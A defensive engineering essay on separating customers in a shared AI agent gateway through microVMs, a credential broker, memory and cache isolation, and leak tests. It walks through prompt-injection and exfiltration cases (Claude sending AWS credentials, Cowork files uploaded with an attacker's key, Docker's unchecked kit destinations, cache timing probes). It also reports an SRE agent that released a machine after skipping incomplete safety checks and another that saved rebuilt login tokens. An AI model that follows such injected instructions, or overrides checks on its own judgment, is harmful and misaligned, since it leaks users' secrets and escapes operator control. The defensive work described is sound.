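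Inside Alice's guest, the agent loop and the shell should have different user IDs. Otherwise a stranger's email could get the agent to run a command that reads the loop's environment or memory. The operator also needs to plan monitoring before the launch, because security software on the host will not detect individual commands inside the guest. The guest can send a log of commands to the host as they run, though hostile code with root's rights in the guest could falsify later entries. That code cannot alter the router's log or a record of network connections kept on the host.

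Separate hosts would add little for these two customers, since both already rely on the operator who would run the machines. They would make sense if Alice required her own administrator or could not accept the remaining risk of an attack through the shared processor.

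## Keeping credentials out of the agent's process

Hostile code in Bob's worker can no longer reach Alice's tokens, but her own worker still needs access to her mail and repository. If her worker holds the tokens, a stranger's email might cause it to send them out. A credential broker prevents this by holding the tokens itself. The worker requests an operation from the broker and gets back only the result.

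### A phishing exercise at Anthropic

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt read like routine instructions, but one setup step told Claude to read `~/.aws/credentials`, the file where Amazon's command-line tools keep cloud credentials, then encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. According to Anthropic, Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

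The model did little to protect the credentials once somebody had run the prompt, though the exercise repeated a single prompt and so doesn't show how often such emails succeed in general. The model's defences compare instructions with what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instructions. Checking the sender would not help the shared gateway either, because if Alice pastes such a prompt into her chat, the router correctly identifies the message as hers.

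Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's surroundings would have worked, such as a network rule that blocks the outgoing message or a file boundary that keeps the agent from reaching the credentials. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* likewise recommends injecting secrets from outside instead of sharing them with the agent through, for example, environment variables.

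### One repository read, step by step

Suppose Alice asks which version of a payment library her shop uses. The model requests the file `package.json`, and her worker sends the broker this message:

```
{"op": "repo.read", "repo": "alice/shop", "path": "package.json"}
```

The message has no field for a user name, a web address or a token. The broker handles it as follows:

```
on request r from connection c:
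    principal = principal_for_uid[peer_uid(c)]
    rule = rules[principal][r.op]          # refuse if there is none
    if r.repo not in rule.repos: refuse
    url  = rule.build_url(r.repo, r.path)  # fixed host and route
    resp = get(url, token=tokens[principal][rule.service],
               follow_redirects=False)
    log(principal, r.op, r.repo, r.path, resp.status)
    send resp.status and resp.body to c
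```

**Identity.** The broker queries the kernel for the user ID of the process at the other end of the connection. Alice's worker runs in a microVM, so that process is the microVM's monitor, which has Alice's user ID. If Bob's worker sends the same message, the broker applies Bob's rules and rejects it because they don't list `alice/shop`. Even if Bob's rules listed that repository by mistake, the broker would attach Bob's token and the repository service would reject it.

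**Operation and destination.** Alice's rules allow `repo.read` on her own repositories. The broker builds the URL itself, with a fixed host, and must encode the path so that characters such as `../` or `?` can't turn a file read into a different request.

The broker checks the service's certificate, then attaches Alice's token and sends the request over an encrypted connection. It doesn't follow redirects, because some HTTP libraries would pass the token on to the new address.

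The broker returns the status and the file's contents to the worker. It leaves out the response headers and its own detailed error messages, which might repeat the original request with the token in it.

Calls to the model take the same route. The broker attaches the operator's API key, tracks each worker's usage and stops forwarding calls once usage reaches a limit. Calling the model is the only operation the rules allow the inbox worker.

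The broker can use the host kernel to identify which microVM sent a request, but not which process inside it. A shell in Alice's guest could therefore send requests to the broker just as the agent loop does. A seccomp filter on the shell can block that connection, although code that gains root in the guest can probably bypass the filter.

### What a compromised worker gains

The table compares four ways of giving Alice's worker access to her repository.

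| Arrangement | What hostile code in the worker can copy | What it can do from inside the worker | If a token leaks from somewhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived token in the environment | A token that works anywhere until someone cancels it | Anything the token permits | It works anywhere until someone cancels it |
| Short-lived, scoped token | A token that works anywhere until it expires | Anything within the token's scope | It works anywhere until it expires |
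| Broker on the same host | No token | Only the operations in Alice's rules | It works anywhere while it is valid |
| Broker with tokens bound to the machine | No token | Only the operations in Alice's rules | It fails without the machine's key |

#### Long-lived tokens

Any code that gains enough rights in a sandbox can read a token held there. Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) describes such a case at the company, which provides sandboxes. When customers logged in to a sandbox with Daytona's own tools, a process in the sandbox received their API credential and kept it in memory. The standard sandbox let its user become root without a password, so anyone with a shell there could read the credential and impersonate the account that had launched the sandbox. A researcher reported the problem on 9 April 2026, and Daytona fixed it the same day.

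This exploit could not work on sandboxes that customers had built without root access. Root access also matters in Alice's guest, where separate user IDs for the agent loop and the shell protect a token only until hostile code becomes root.

#### Short-lived and scoped tokens

A short token lifetime helps only if the thief is slow to use the token. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports an experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University, who published 300 software images containing decoy keys. For the first 100 images, the median time before somebody used the Amazon cloud key was 51 seconds, and every key was in use within 15 minutes. A one-hour token would typically have had about 59 minutes left when first used. An attacker who deliberately extracts Alice's token could be even faster, because they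 are already waiting for it.

The OpenAI keys attracted a different kind of thief. Strangers tested them soon after each publication and then left them alone for weeks. About a month after the last publication, someone used up one account's balance with 143 requests in under 24 hours. The researchers suspect that the first thieves had sold the keys in the meantime. A one-hour token would have expired before any buyer could use it.

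Narrow permissions also helped. In the second part of the experiment, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used those to run up model charges. For Alice's worker, a suitable scope might be read access to one repository.

Something outside the worker has to issue the short-lived tokens. If the worker holds the long-lived refresh token used to get them, hostile code can copy that instead. Microsoft's documentation describes an issuer called an identity sidecar, which runs apart from the agent and gives each tool process a token when it makes a call. According to the documentation, this makes credential theft structurally impossible.

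Hostile code running in the tool could still copy the token, because the tool process receives it even though the model never does. The network proxy might stop the code from sending the token out. If it doesn't, the copy works until the token expires, which takes about an hour for Azure's managed identities.

#### Tokens bound to a machine

A bound token works only with a private key. When the service issues the token, it records the matching public key. It then rejects any request that uses the token without a fresh signature made with the private key. In one standard method, the signature covers the type of request and its web address, so a thief can't reuse the signature for a different request. If the private key is kept in a security chip that makes signatures but never releases the key, the token is useless on any other machine.

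If a broker already keeps the token out of Alice's worker, binding mainly protects the broker's own copies, such as those in a backup, a crash dump or a careless log entry. It adds no protection against hostile code in the worker. It doesn't separate Alice from Bob either, because their workers are on the same machine. The operator has to ensure that only the broker's user ID can ask the chip for signatures. Binding also requires support from the outside service, and many services accept only bearer tokens.

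### Brokers for tools that expect a token

Programs such as `git` and package managers aren't written to call an operation like `repo.read`. They are written to read a token and contact the service themselves. A proxy can give them a placeholder token and replace it with the real one after the request leaves the sandbox.

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in microVMs. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the agent normally sees only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. A proxy on the host intercepts each outgoing request, identifies the service from the destination, and overwrites the authorisation header with the real credential.

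A proxy can leak a credential if it replaces the placeholder in the wrong part of a request. For credentials that don't fit the usual pattern, Docker has an experimental feature that replaces the placeholder anywhere in a request to an approved host. If that host lets users post comments, hostile code could put the placeholder in a comment. The service would then store the real credential in the comment, where the code could read it. Docker recommends the ordinary method wherever possible.

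SSH keys can stay outside the sandbox too. Docker forwards requests to the SSH agent, a program on the developer's machine that signs with the keys it holds. Code in the sandbox can ask for signatures but cannot read or copy a key.

Microsoft gives its Azure SRE Agent a much narrower placeholder. The company didn't have to rewrite `git` or its own command-line tools, because they still request credentials in the usual way. Each receives an opaque handle that is valid for only one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. When `git` pushes a branch, the proxy checks all four before it attaches a short-lived credential to the request. A handle for one repository doesn't work for another repository or for a public gist (a page for sharing snippets of code), and a copy of the handle doesn't work once the push is finished.

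The login code and credentials are now outside the agent's virtual machine, so the agent can no longer inspect the code or renew the credentials. This would have prevented the incident in which the agent rebuilt GitHub's login procedure and saved the new tokens to disk.

Docker's built-in rule for GitHub is much broader. It attaches the token to requests to six domains, including the gist domain. Hostile code could therefore use the developer's token to publish private code in a gist, if the token's permissions and the network rules allow it. For Alice's worker, the operator should prefer limits like Microsoft's, which cover the repository and the operation as well as the domain.

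### An approved domain and an attacker's key

Keeping credentials out of the worker doesn't prevent an attacker from bringing in a credential. Anthropic learned this with Claude Cowork, which keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's store for secrets. The virtual machine gets its own token for each session, with fewer rights than the user has. Revoking that token leaves the user's login intact.

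Cowork's network filter had to let the virtual machine contact `api.anthropic.com`, because the product cannot work without it. An outside researcher showed how to exploit this exception:

1. A malicious file in the user's folder contains hidden instructions and an API key that belongs to the attacker.
2. Claude follows the instructions and reads other files in the folder.
3. It uploads them to Anthropic's file storage service with the attacker's key.
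4. The filter checks the destination, finds an approved domain and lets the request through.
5. The files arrive in the attacker's account.

None of the user's credentials leaked, and the virtual machine worked as intended. The filter checked the destination but not whose account would receive the data. Anthropic now treats approving a domain as permission to use every function available there.

To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API. The proxy forwards only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's server fetch data from elsewhere. The check has to happen on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from those of any other customer.

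Code that gains root access inside the virtual machine may be able to tamper with a proxy running there. The shared gateway can avoid this because its broker runs on the host and gets the worker's identity from the kernel.

If Alice's worker could contact the repository service directly, a stranger's email could include a token for the stranger's own account and tell the worker to upload her code there. The broker's messages have no field for a token, so this attack fails as long as the worker has no other route to the service. A proxy that accepts ordinary web requests has to remove every credential from a request before adding its own, because replacing only one header may leave the attacker's key in another.

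### Docker's unapproved destinations

Brokers can also send the real credential to the wrong place. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that Endor Labs researcher Peyton Kennedy discovered and published on 30 November 2026. The flaw involved kits, which are packaged agent configurations that developers can get from third parties.

When a developer first runs a third-party kit, Docker prompts them to choose which credentials the kit may use and records the domains that may receive them. For example, the developer might allow the kit to use an Anthropic key at `api.anthropic.com`. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, on later runs Docker checked only whether the developer had approved the service, not whether the domain had changed.

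An attacker could publish a harmless kit, wait for developers to approve it and then release an update that named the attacker's own server as the destination. The next time a developer ran the kit, Docker's proxy would attach the real key to a request to that server without asking for approval again. Docker's manual correctly described the intended behaviour, which was to request new approval whenever a kit added domains, but the software did not enforce this.

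The flaw affected 13 services that shared the same code, including Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub. It was present from version 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November. Kennedy demonstrated the attack with a test key for Anthropic's service. PCQuest reports that the published findings do not confirm any widespread exploitation.

Victims would have had trouble noticing the theft. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the security logs did not show that the proxy had added a key, so the activity looked legitimate. Developers therefore cannot use those logs to rule out a theft that happened before they upgraded. Anyone who ran third-party kits on an affected version has reason to replace the keys those kits could use.

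Version 0.55.0 enforces the approved destinations separately for API keys and for OAuth logins. It also treats an approval that lists no destinations as no approval at all, because an empty list could otherwise mean that any destination is acceptable. Docker had made a similar change on 3 November in version 0.51.0, when it stopped replacing placeholders for custom secrets that had no destination hosts.

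In the shared gateway, only the operator should be able to change the broker's rules. If a worker's add-ons or repository settings could add a destination to them, Bob's agent could install an update with the same effect as the malicious kit.

### Does a broker only concentrate authority?

A broker that serves Alice, Bob and the inbox holds all five credentials in one process, as the old gateway did, so hostile code running in the broker could steal them all. The broker also acts for principals with different rights, so even without hostile code it could become a confused deputy, like the compiler Hardy described.

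Much less can go wrong in the broker than in the gateway, because the broker runs no model, shell or plug-ins. It reads short messages with a few fixed fields and passes files back without interpreting them. But it still contains an HTTP library and encryption code, and a bug like Heartbleed there could expose every customer.

The operator can reduce this risk by giving each customer a separate small broker with its own user ID and keeping the shared credentials in another broker. If Bob exploited a flaw in his own broker, he would not expose any other customer's tokens. With only Alice and Bob as customers, this protection is worth running two extra processes.

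Whether the broker becomes a confused deputy depends on how it decides which authority to use. It avoids the problem under four conditions.

**The broker identifies each worker itself.** A broker listening on a network port on the local machine may accept requests from any process that can connect. Docker Sandboxes had an unauthenticated port of this kind for fetching code from some sandboxes. Version 0.54.0 replaced it on 16 November 2026 with a socket restricted to the developer's user ID. According to the release notes, going back to the port exposes the repository and its history to other local accounts.

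Each stored credential also needs to be tied to its owner. Docker makes stored service credentials available to all sandboxes by default, which is convenient for a single developer. If the operator stored Alice's repository token that way, the proxy would attach it to Bob's requests too. Docker has an option that limits a credential to one sandbox, and an operator with several customers would need to use it for every credential.

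Workers must also be unable to bypass the broker. On Linux servers without a keychain, Docker stores credentials in a file, and any process that can read the file can use them. The broker's token file has the same weakness, so it should belong to the broker's user ID, and no worker should run under that ID.

**The broker's destinations are fixed.** It checks every request against the operator's rules, even if the worker has made the same request before. Docker recorded the right domains but did not check them on later runs.

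**Its operations are narrow.** An operation such as "fetch this address with Alice's token" would leave the important decisions to whoever controls the worker. With `repo.read` on a named repository, they can choose only which file to read.

**It keeps a separate log for each customer.** Each entry should record the worker, operation, destination, credential name and result, but never the credential itself. An entry that records only that a connection was allowed would not reveal an attack like the one on Docker. Separate logs let the operator show Alice every use of her tokens without revealing Bob's activity. Workers must not be able to write to these logs.

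The broker still relies on one set of labels, a table that connects user IDs with customers and tokens. If the operator enters Alice's token under Bob's name, the broker will use it for Bob. Unlike the gateway's labels, this table doesn't change while the broker handles requests. The operator changes it when a customer joins or leaves, or a token needs replacing.

### Misuse of legitimate access

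A broker cannot stop a worker from misusing access that the broker's rules allow. Suppose a stranger's email gets Alice's mail worker to find her latest contract and forward it to the stranger. The broker receives one request to read a message and another to send one. Both come from the right worker and the rules allow both, so the broker carries them out. The stranger gets the contract without ever getting Alice's token. As Anthropic points out, the log of such an attack only shows a successful, authorised call.

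Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent made a harmful mistake of this kind with no attacker involved. Its instructions were to shut down and release a virtual machine after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent found a past case in its memory where releasing a machine had been safe, and went ahead. It had the authority to do this and didn't steal credentials or bypass the network rules.

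A permitted request can also return a secret. The same agent once came across a customer's credential in a code repository. It repeated the credential in its report and also stored it in memory, along with a warning that nobody should use it. The broker's precautions don't apply to such a secret, because it arrives as ordinary file contents. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes recognisable secrets from tool output before the model receives it. A filter for Alice's worker would also have to be outside the worker, and could still miss a password in an unusual format.

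Microsoft currently requires a person to approve every change the agent makes to a production system. The agent can read without approval, and deletions are blocked. Microsoft considers this policy safe but crude, because it treats restarting a test machine the same as restarting a critical one. The company is building a separate guard that will check the operation, the target and whether the evidence is current, and will let only low-risk changes proceed without a person's approval. Microsoft describes this as the least settled part of its design.

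The broker is a good place to enforce Alice's approvals. When her worker asks to send a message to a new address, the broker can hold the request and ask her through the router. The broker should write the question itself, using the actual recipient and attachments, because hostile code in the worker could describe them falsely. Approval requests should be rare enough that Alice keeps reading them.

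Narrower rules reduce the need for approvals. For example, if Alice wants help with replies, the rules can let her worker write drafts, which she sends herself. The broker can also limit how many files a worker reads in an hour, so that hostile code cannot quickly copy a whole repository.

If the operator notices an attack, they can cut off the worker's access immediately by removing its entry from the broker's table, and Alice doesn't have to replace her tokens. She can see in her log which messages and files the worker requested, but she still has to work out which requests were hers.

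## Finding what is still shared and testing the separation

Alice's and Bob's workers now have separate memory, files and user IDs, and the broker holds their tokens. Their data can still mix in services that both workers use and in conversations that both customers join. The kernel doesn't enforce separation there, so the operator has to find and close these gaps one at a time.

### Conversations with more than one principal

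Suppose the agent answers questions in a group chat where Alice, Bob and the operator discuss a planned outage. If Alice's worker serves this chat, the model's context (the text it receives with each call) will contain both Bob's messages and whatever the worker has retrieved for Alice. Bob can then ask for that material or steer tools that use Alice's tokens, so the group chat needs its own worker, without access to either customer's tokens. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied mix trusted and untrusted text in one context.

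It also needs a rule for what the agent may recall there. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes storing each remembered item with its audience, the set of people present when the agent learned it. An item F may enter a conversation C only if

V(C) ⊆ Aud(F)

where V(C) is everyone who can now read the conversation and Aud(F) is the item's audience. Something Alice said privately can't enter the group chat, because Bob wasn't in its audience. Something she said in the group can later enter her private chat. If the program can't tell who is present, it admits only public items. The check comes before the model call because a filter on the answer would act only after the model had read the item.

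In Liu's 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden item entered the context. The rule is a fixed comparison, so this result mainly shows that the program applied the rule correctly in those cases. Summaries that combine facts from several audiences were a problem because they have no single audience, and Liu's system withholds them from everyone except the agent's owner.

The rule limits who can learn something, but it doesn't stop one user from influencing another's conversation. If Bob writes hostile instructions in the group chat, the rule lets them into Alice's private conversation, where the model could follow them using her tokens. Alice's worker should therefore not read the group's memory.

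### Long-term memory and transcripts

If both workers save notes in one searchable store, Bob's search can return Alice's notes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment, MemLeak, in which any one of three measures blocked this: using separate stores, filtering the search by owner, or checking who owns each result.

Removing other users' notes after the search can leave the agent with nothing useful. In the shared store that So and colleagues tested, every retrieved note belonged to another user for 79.5% of the apps that tasks required. Filtering by user within the search avoids that problem, but a bug can still cause the search to run without the filter. Separate stores, each readable by only one worker, are safer for Alice and Bob.

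Transcripts need the same treatment. OpenClaw's *Configuration* explains the setting `tools.sessions.visibility`, which determines which sessions an agent's session tools can read, search or message.

| Value | Sessions within reach |
|---|---|
| `self` | The current session |
| `tree` | The current session and those it started; from the main session, all of the same agent's sessions |
| `agent` | All of the same agent's sessions, including those with other people |
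| `all` (the default) | Every session on the gateway |

Setting `tools.agentToAgent.enabled` to `false` blocks ordinary access between agents, although under `tree` or `all` an agent can still reach helper sessions it started under another agent. The operator can instead use `tools.agentToAgent.allow` to list the agents that may reach one another. An empty list counts as no list, so deleting the last agent from it lets every agent reach every other again.

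The setting `session.dmScope` is easy to misread. It can give each person a separate conversation, but it doesn't restrict the session tools.

According to OpenClaw's *Session tools*, when several people have steered one turn, the tools require an argument naming the person whose authority applies. OpenClaw rejects the name of anyone who took no part in the turn. But because the model supplies the argument, the model might name Alice for something Bob requested.

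These settings help keep Alice's mail agent apart from her code agent on one gateway. Alice and Bob need separate gateways, because the session tools cannot reach sessions on another gateway.

### Databases, messaging accounts, logs and backups

**Databases.** Both workers may use an invoice tool that connects to a database through one service account, a login meant for programs. The database then can't distinguish Alice's requests from Bob's. A query without `WHERE customer = 'bob'` returns Alice's invoices too, and hostile code in Bob's worker can leave that condition out. The operator should create a database account for each customer, with rights only to that customer's data, and keep the passwords in the broker. Some databases can instead limit rows according to a value set for each connection, but this doesn't keep customers' data separate if the worker can change the value.

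**Messaging accounts.** The agent probably talks to both customers through one bot account. Anyone with that account's token can read and write in both chats, so only the router should have it. OpenClaw lets only the gateway's owner use its tools for contacting outside conversations, because those tools use the gateway's own channel credentials. Direct messages in OpenClaw can have separate addresses but share one session, so separate chat windows don't prove that the contexts are separate.

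**Logs and backups.** One log collector or nightly backup often covers the whole machine. An engineer who sends Bob an extract from a shared log may include Alice's messages. Separate log files for each customer, and backups encrypted with a different key for each, limit the risk of exposing one customer's data to another. A careless restore can put Alice's files back under Bob's user ID, or bring back old broker rules that grant access the operator had removed. A practice restore can reveal these errors. Deleted conversations may also remain, because OpenClaw archives the transcripts of deleted sessions by default.

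### Caches at the model provider

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can begin an answer. Many providers save the result, so a later prompt with the same beginning can skip part of this work. This is called prompt caching, and it makes the first word arrive sooner. If Bob guesses how one of Alice's prompts begins and gets an unusually quick response, he can infer that somebody recently sent that text.

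Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared 250 response times for these partly repeated prompts with 250 for completely new ones. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their users. At least five providers made changes after the researchers alerted them.

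Gu and colleagues could not recover an unknown prompt piece by piece. The attacker must pick the right continuation from many candidates, and each guess is cached, which spoils repeated measurements. Gu and colleagues expected known templates with a few private details to be easier targets. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) cites an attack, InputSnatch, that recovered the exact text in 62% of cases in a medical setting.

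An operator can recreate this leak even when the provider separates its customers properly. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that connected directly. When requests went through OpenRouter, which forwards its users' prompts under its own provider accounts, all three providers shared caches between users. Groq reported cache hits in 100% of the tests and OpenAI in 4.8%, while response times revealed the sharing at Fireworks. The sharing stopped when each user supplied their own provider key. The broker has the same weakness as OpenRouter because it sends Alice's and Bob's prompts with one API key.

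The table shows where caches are separate today and what the operator can do where they are not. It draws on documentation from OpenAI and Microsoft and on Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. The last row covers vLLM, a program for running models on one's own machines, and comes from *Governing the KV Cache* (2026).

| Service | Caches are separate for each | To separate Alice from Bob |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Organisation | Send a different `prompt_cache_key` for each |
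| Anthropic's own API, Claude Platform on AWS, Microsoft Foundry | Workspace, a subdivision of an organisation | Use an API key from a different workspace for each |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google-managed Google Cloud | Organisation | Use separate organisations |
| Azure OpenAI | Subscription | Use separate subscriptions |
| vLLM 0.9 or later | Value of `cache_salt` | Send a different value for each |

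OpenAI says only that separate keys help prevent this kind of guessing, so the operator should test whether they do. The broker has to choose the key or value. Otherwise, hostile code in Bob's worker could send Alice's.

With separate caches, the provider processes the same standard instructions once for each customer. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that this kind of isolation lengthened the typical wait for the first word by about 45% on a mid-sized model under moderate load. In their alternative, customers share the cache, but once somebody has tried too many continuations of one sensitive text, the system delays its answers so that cache hits look like misses. With only three workers, the operator can accept the extra processing and delay of separate caches.

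### The host

The workers still share a processor, a disk, a network address and the operator's administrators. If Bob's agent floods a mail service with requests, the service may block the shared address, which would also block Alice's requests. The broker can prevent this by limiting each customer's requests.

Developers sometimes give every worker the same folder of downloaded packages to speed up builds. Bob could then replace a package that Alice's worker later installs and runs. Each customer needs a separate folder, unless they all share one that no worker can change.

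### The test procedure

The operator should run the tests on a copy of the system with test accounts, starting with the old shared gateway. If the old gateway passes a test it should fail, the test probably can't detect the leak.

#### 1. Search for planted credentials

Operators can test the separation with dummy credentials, each containing a different random string. They put dummy mail and repository tokens for Alice and Bob in the broker, and a dummy password for each principal in a chat message or an enquiry. They then search for each string in every other principal's worker, including its memory, environment, files and logs. If the worker is a microVM, they can pause it and search a copy of its memory from the host. The search also covers crash dumps, swap and the latest backup.

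HTTP headers often contain credentials in Base64, an encoding in which the same string can appear in three forms depending on its position. A search for a credential therefore needs to cover all three forms as well as the plain text.

The dummy tokens should appear only in the broker and its token file, not even in their owner's worker. The password Alice typed should appear in her own worker and transcript, and perhaps briefly in the router. If the search doesn't find it in her worker, the search is faulty.

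OpenClaw's `sessions_history` tool is unreliable for this search because it removes text that looks like a credential and shortens long messages, so a leaked token may not show up. The raw transcript is in OpenClaw's SQLite database.

#### 2. Compare descriptors and user IDs with the plan

As root on the host, run:

```
for pid in $(pgrep firecracker); do
    grep -E '^(Uid|Gid|Groups|CapEff):' /proc/$pid/status
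    ls -l /proc/$pid/fd
done
```

The same applies to the router and broker, and to the agent loop and shell inside each guest. The list of descriptors shows a socket only as a number, but `ss -xp` helps identify the process at the other end of a Unix socket.

The `Uid` line for Alice's monitor should show her worker's user ID four times, for the real, effective, saved and filesystem IDs. `CapEff` should be all zeros, and every group and descriptor should be on a list that the operator wrote before the test. An unexplained descriptor counts as a failure until somebody identifies it.

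#### 3. Ask for Alice's data as Bob

Testers should try every tool through every message channel, including the group chat, an account with Alice's display name and an email to the public inbox. They should then send the same requests directly to the broker from a shell in Bob's guest. If they test only through the model, its refusal can hide a missing check in the broker.

The broker or the outside service should refuse each request and log the refusal. The error should be the same whether or not Alice's repository exists, so that Bob can't use errors to discover its name.

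The agent's own report of what it did is not enough evidence. In their tests, So and colleagues identified the account behind every call and compared the other user's data before and after each run. This comparison missed cases where the agent only read somebody's mail, which made up most of the misuse in Gmail, so the test accounts also need to record reads.

#### 4. Send simultaneous requests with equal IDs

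A useful test has Alice's and Bob's workers number their requests from 0 and send them at the same moment, as in the MCP fault. Each request contains a unique marker, which must also appear in its answer. The test mixes slow requests with fast ones and cancels some halfway, because earlier leaks depended on overlaps and unread answers. The requests go through the router, the broker and any shared tool server.

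*Expected result:* Every answer, progress message and error reaches the worker that made the request.

#### 5. Revoke one token

Cancel Alice's mail token at the mail service while all the workers are busy.

Her mail requests should stop, including those on connections already open. Her repository access and everything belonging to Bob and the inbox should keep working. If Bob's mail stops too, the workers share a token or a connection.

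The operator should also test the model keys. According to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, archiving a workspace immediately revokes all its API keys and can't be undone. If all three workers use one workspace, archiving it to stop Alice's worker also stops the other two. The operator should test archiving on a disposable workspace.

#### 6. Probe the provider's cache

An operator can repeat the method of Gu and colleagues by having Alice's worker send the random letters and Bob's worker send the prompt with the same beginning. These probes should alternate with new prompts, so that changes in the provider's load affect both equally. The operator can then compare response times and read the number of cached tokens, which many providers report. When Fahey tested Groq through OpenRouter, the response times were inconclusive, and Fahey detected the sharing only from the reported number.

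*Expected result:* Alice's worker gets cache hits on its own repeated prompts, and Bob's worker gets none on hers.

Heavy traffic can make a timing leak harder to detect. In Abu Bakar's main experiment, the gap between cached and uncached times, relative to their normal variation, fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two extra clients sent requests. Operators who run their own model server should therefore test it when it is quiet as well as when it is busy.

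#### 7. Repeat after each upgrade

The tests should run after every upgrade, because defaults can change. In OpenClaw's documentation from February 2026, the default for session visibility was `tree`, but now it is `all`. If an operator never set the value, upgrading alone could have given agents much wider access to one another. The tests should also run after the operator adds a tool or removes an agent.

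### The five credentials before and after

The table shows what hostile code running for each principal could do before and after the split. "Copy" means the code can get the credential itself, and "use" means it can act with the credential only through the broker.

| Principal | Alice's mail token | Alice's repository token | Bob's mail token | Bob's repository token | Model API key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
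| Alice | Copy → use | Copy → use | Copy → none | Copy → none | Copy → use |
| Bob | Copy → none | Copy → none | Copy → use | Copy → use | Copy → use |
| Strangers writing to the inbox | Copy → none | Copy → none | Copy → none | Copy → none | Copy → use |
| Operator | Copy → copy | Copy → copy | Copy → copy | Copy → copy | Copy → copy |

Before the split, Alice, Bob and the strangers could copy a credential in all 15 of their cells. Now they can't copy any, but in seven of those cells they can still use one. The strangers' row covers only the public inbox, because a stranger who emails Alice's own mailbox could still misuse the access in her row. If the broker has a separate model key for each customer to keep the caches apart, the last column stands for several keys.

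### What clean trials show

Suppose step 4 produces no leaks in N trials. If each trial independently leaks with probability p, the chance of N clean trials is (1 − p)^N. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the leak rate, which is approximately 3/N because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 300 clean trials, the leak rate could still be as high as 1%. At 10,000 requests a day, that would be 100 leaks a day. If a fault as rare as GitHub's had a 0.001% chance of appearing in each trial, the operator would have only about a 0.3% chance of seeing it in 300 trials. Lowering the upper limit on the leak rate from 1% to 0.001% would take 300,000 clean trials.

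The trials must also be independent. In So and colleagues' experiments, agents without stored memory never used another person's account in 500 runs, which would give a bound of 0.6% if the runs were independent. But many runs repeated the same tasks, so they count as fewer than 500 independent trials. Sending one request 300 times may test the same path through the code 300 times, so the operator should vary the tools, timing, order and length of the requests.

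The bound describes the average rate for requests like those in the test, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts. Honest clients may rarely produce matching request numbers at the same moment, but an attacker can do so on purpose. Yan and Zhang consider attackers who adjust each probe based on earlier response times, clear the cache with unrelated requests and train their own models to guess better. An attacker who finds a weakness that random trials would trigger once in a million requests may be able to exploit it on every attempt.

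Testers who adapt their own attacks can find some of these weaknesses, but if they fail, the operator still has no reliable estimate of how often attacks would succeed. Steps 1 and 2 provide better evidence that the separation will withstand a determined attacker. If Alice's tokens are absent from Bob's worker and none of the worker's descriptors gives access to them, hostile code there has to compromise the broker, the microVM or the kernel to get them.
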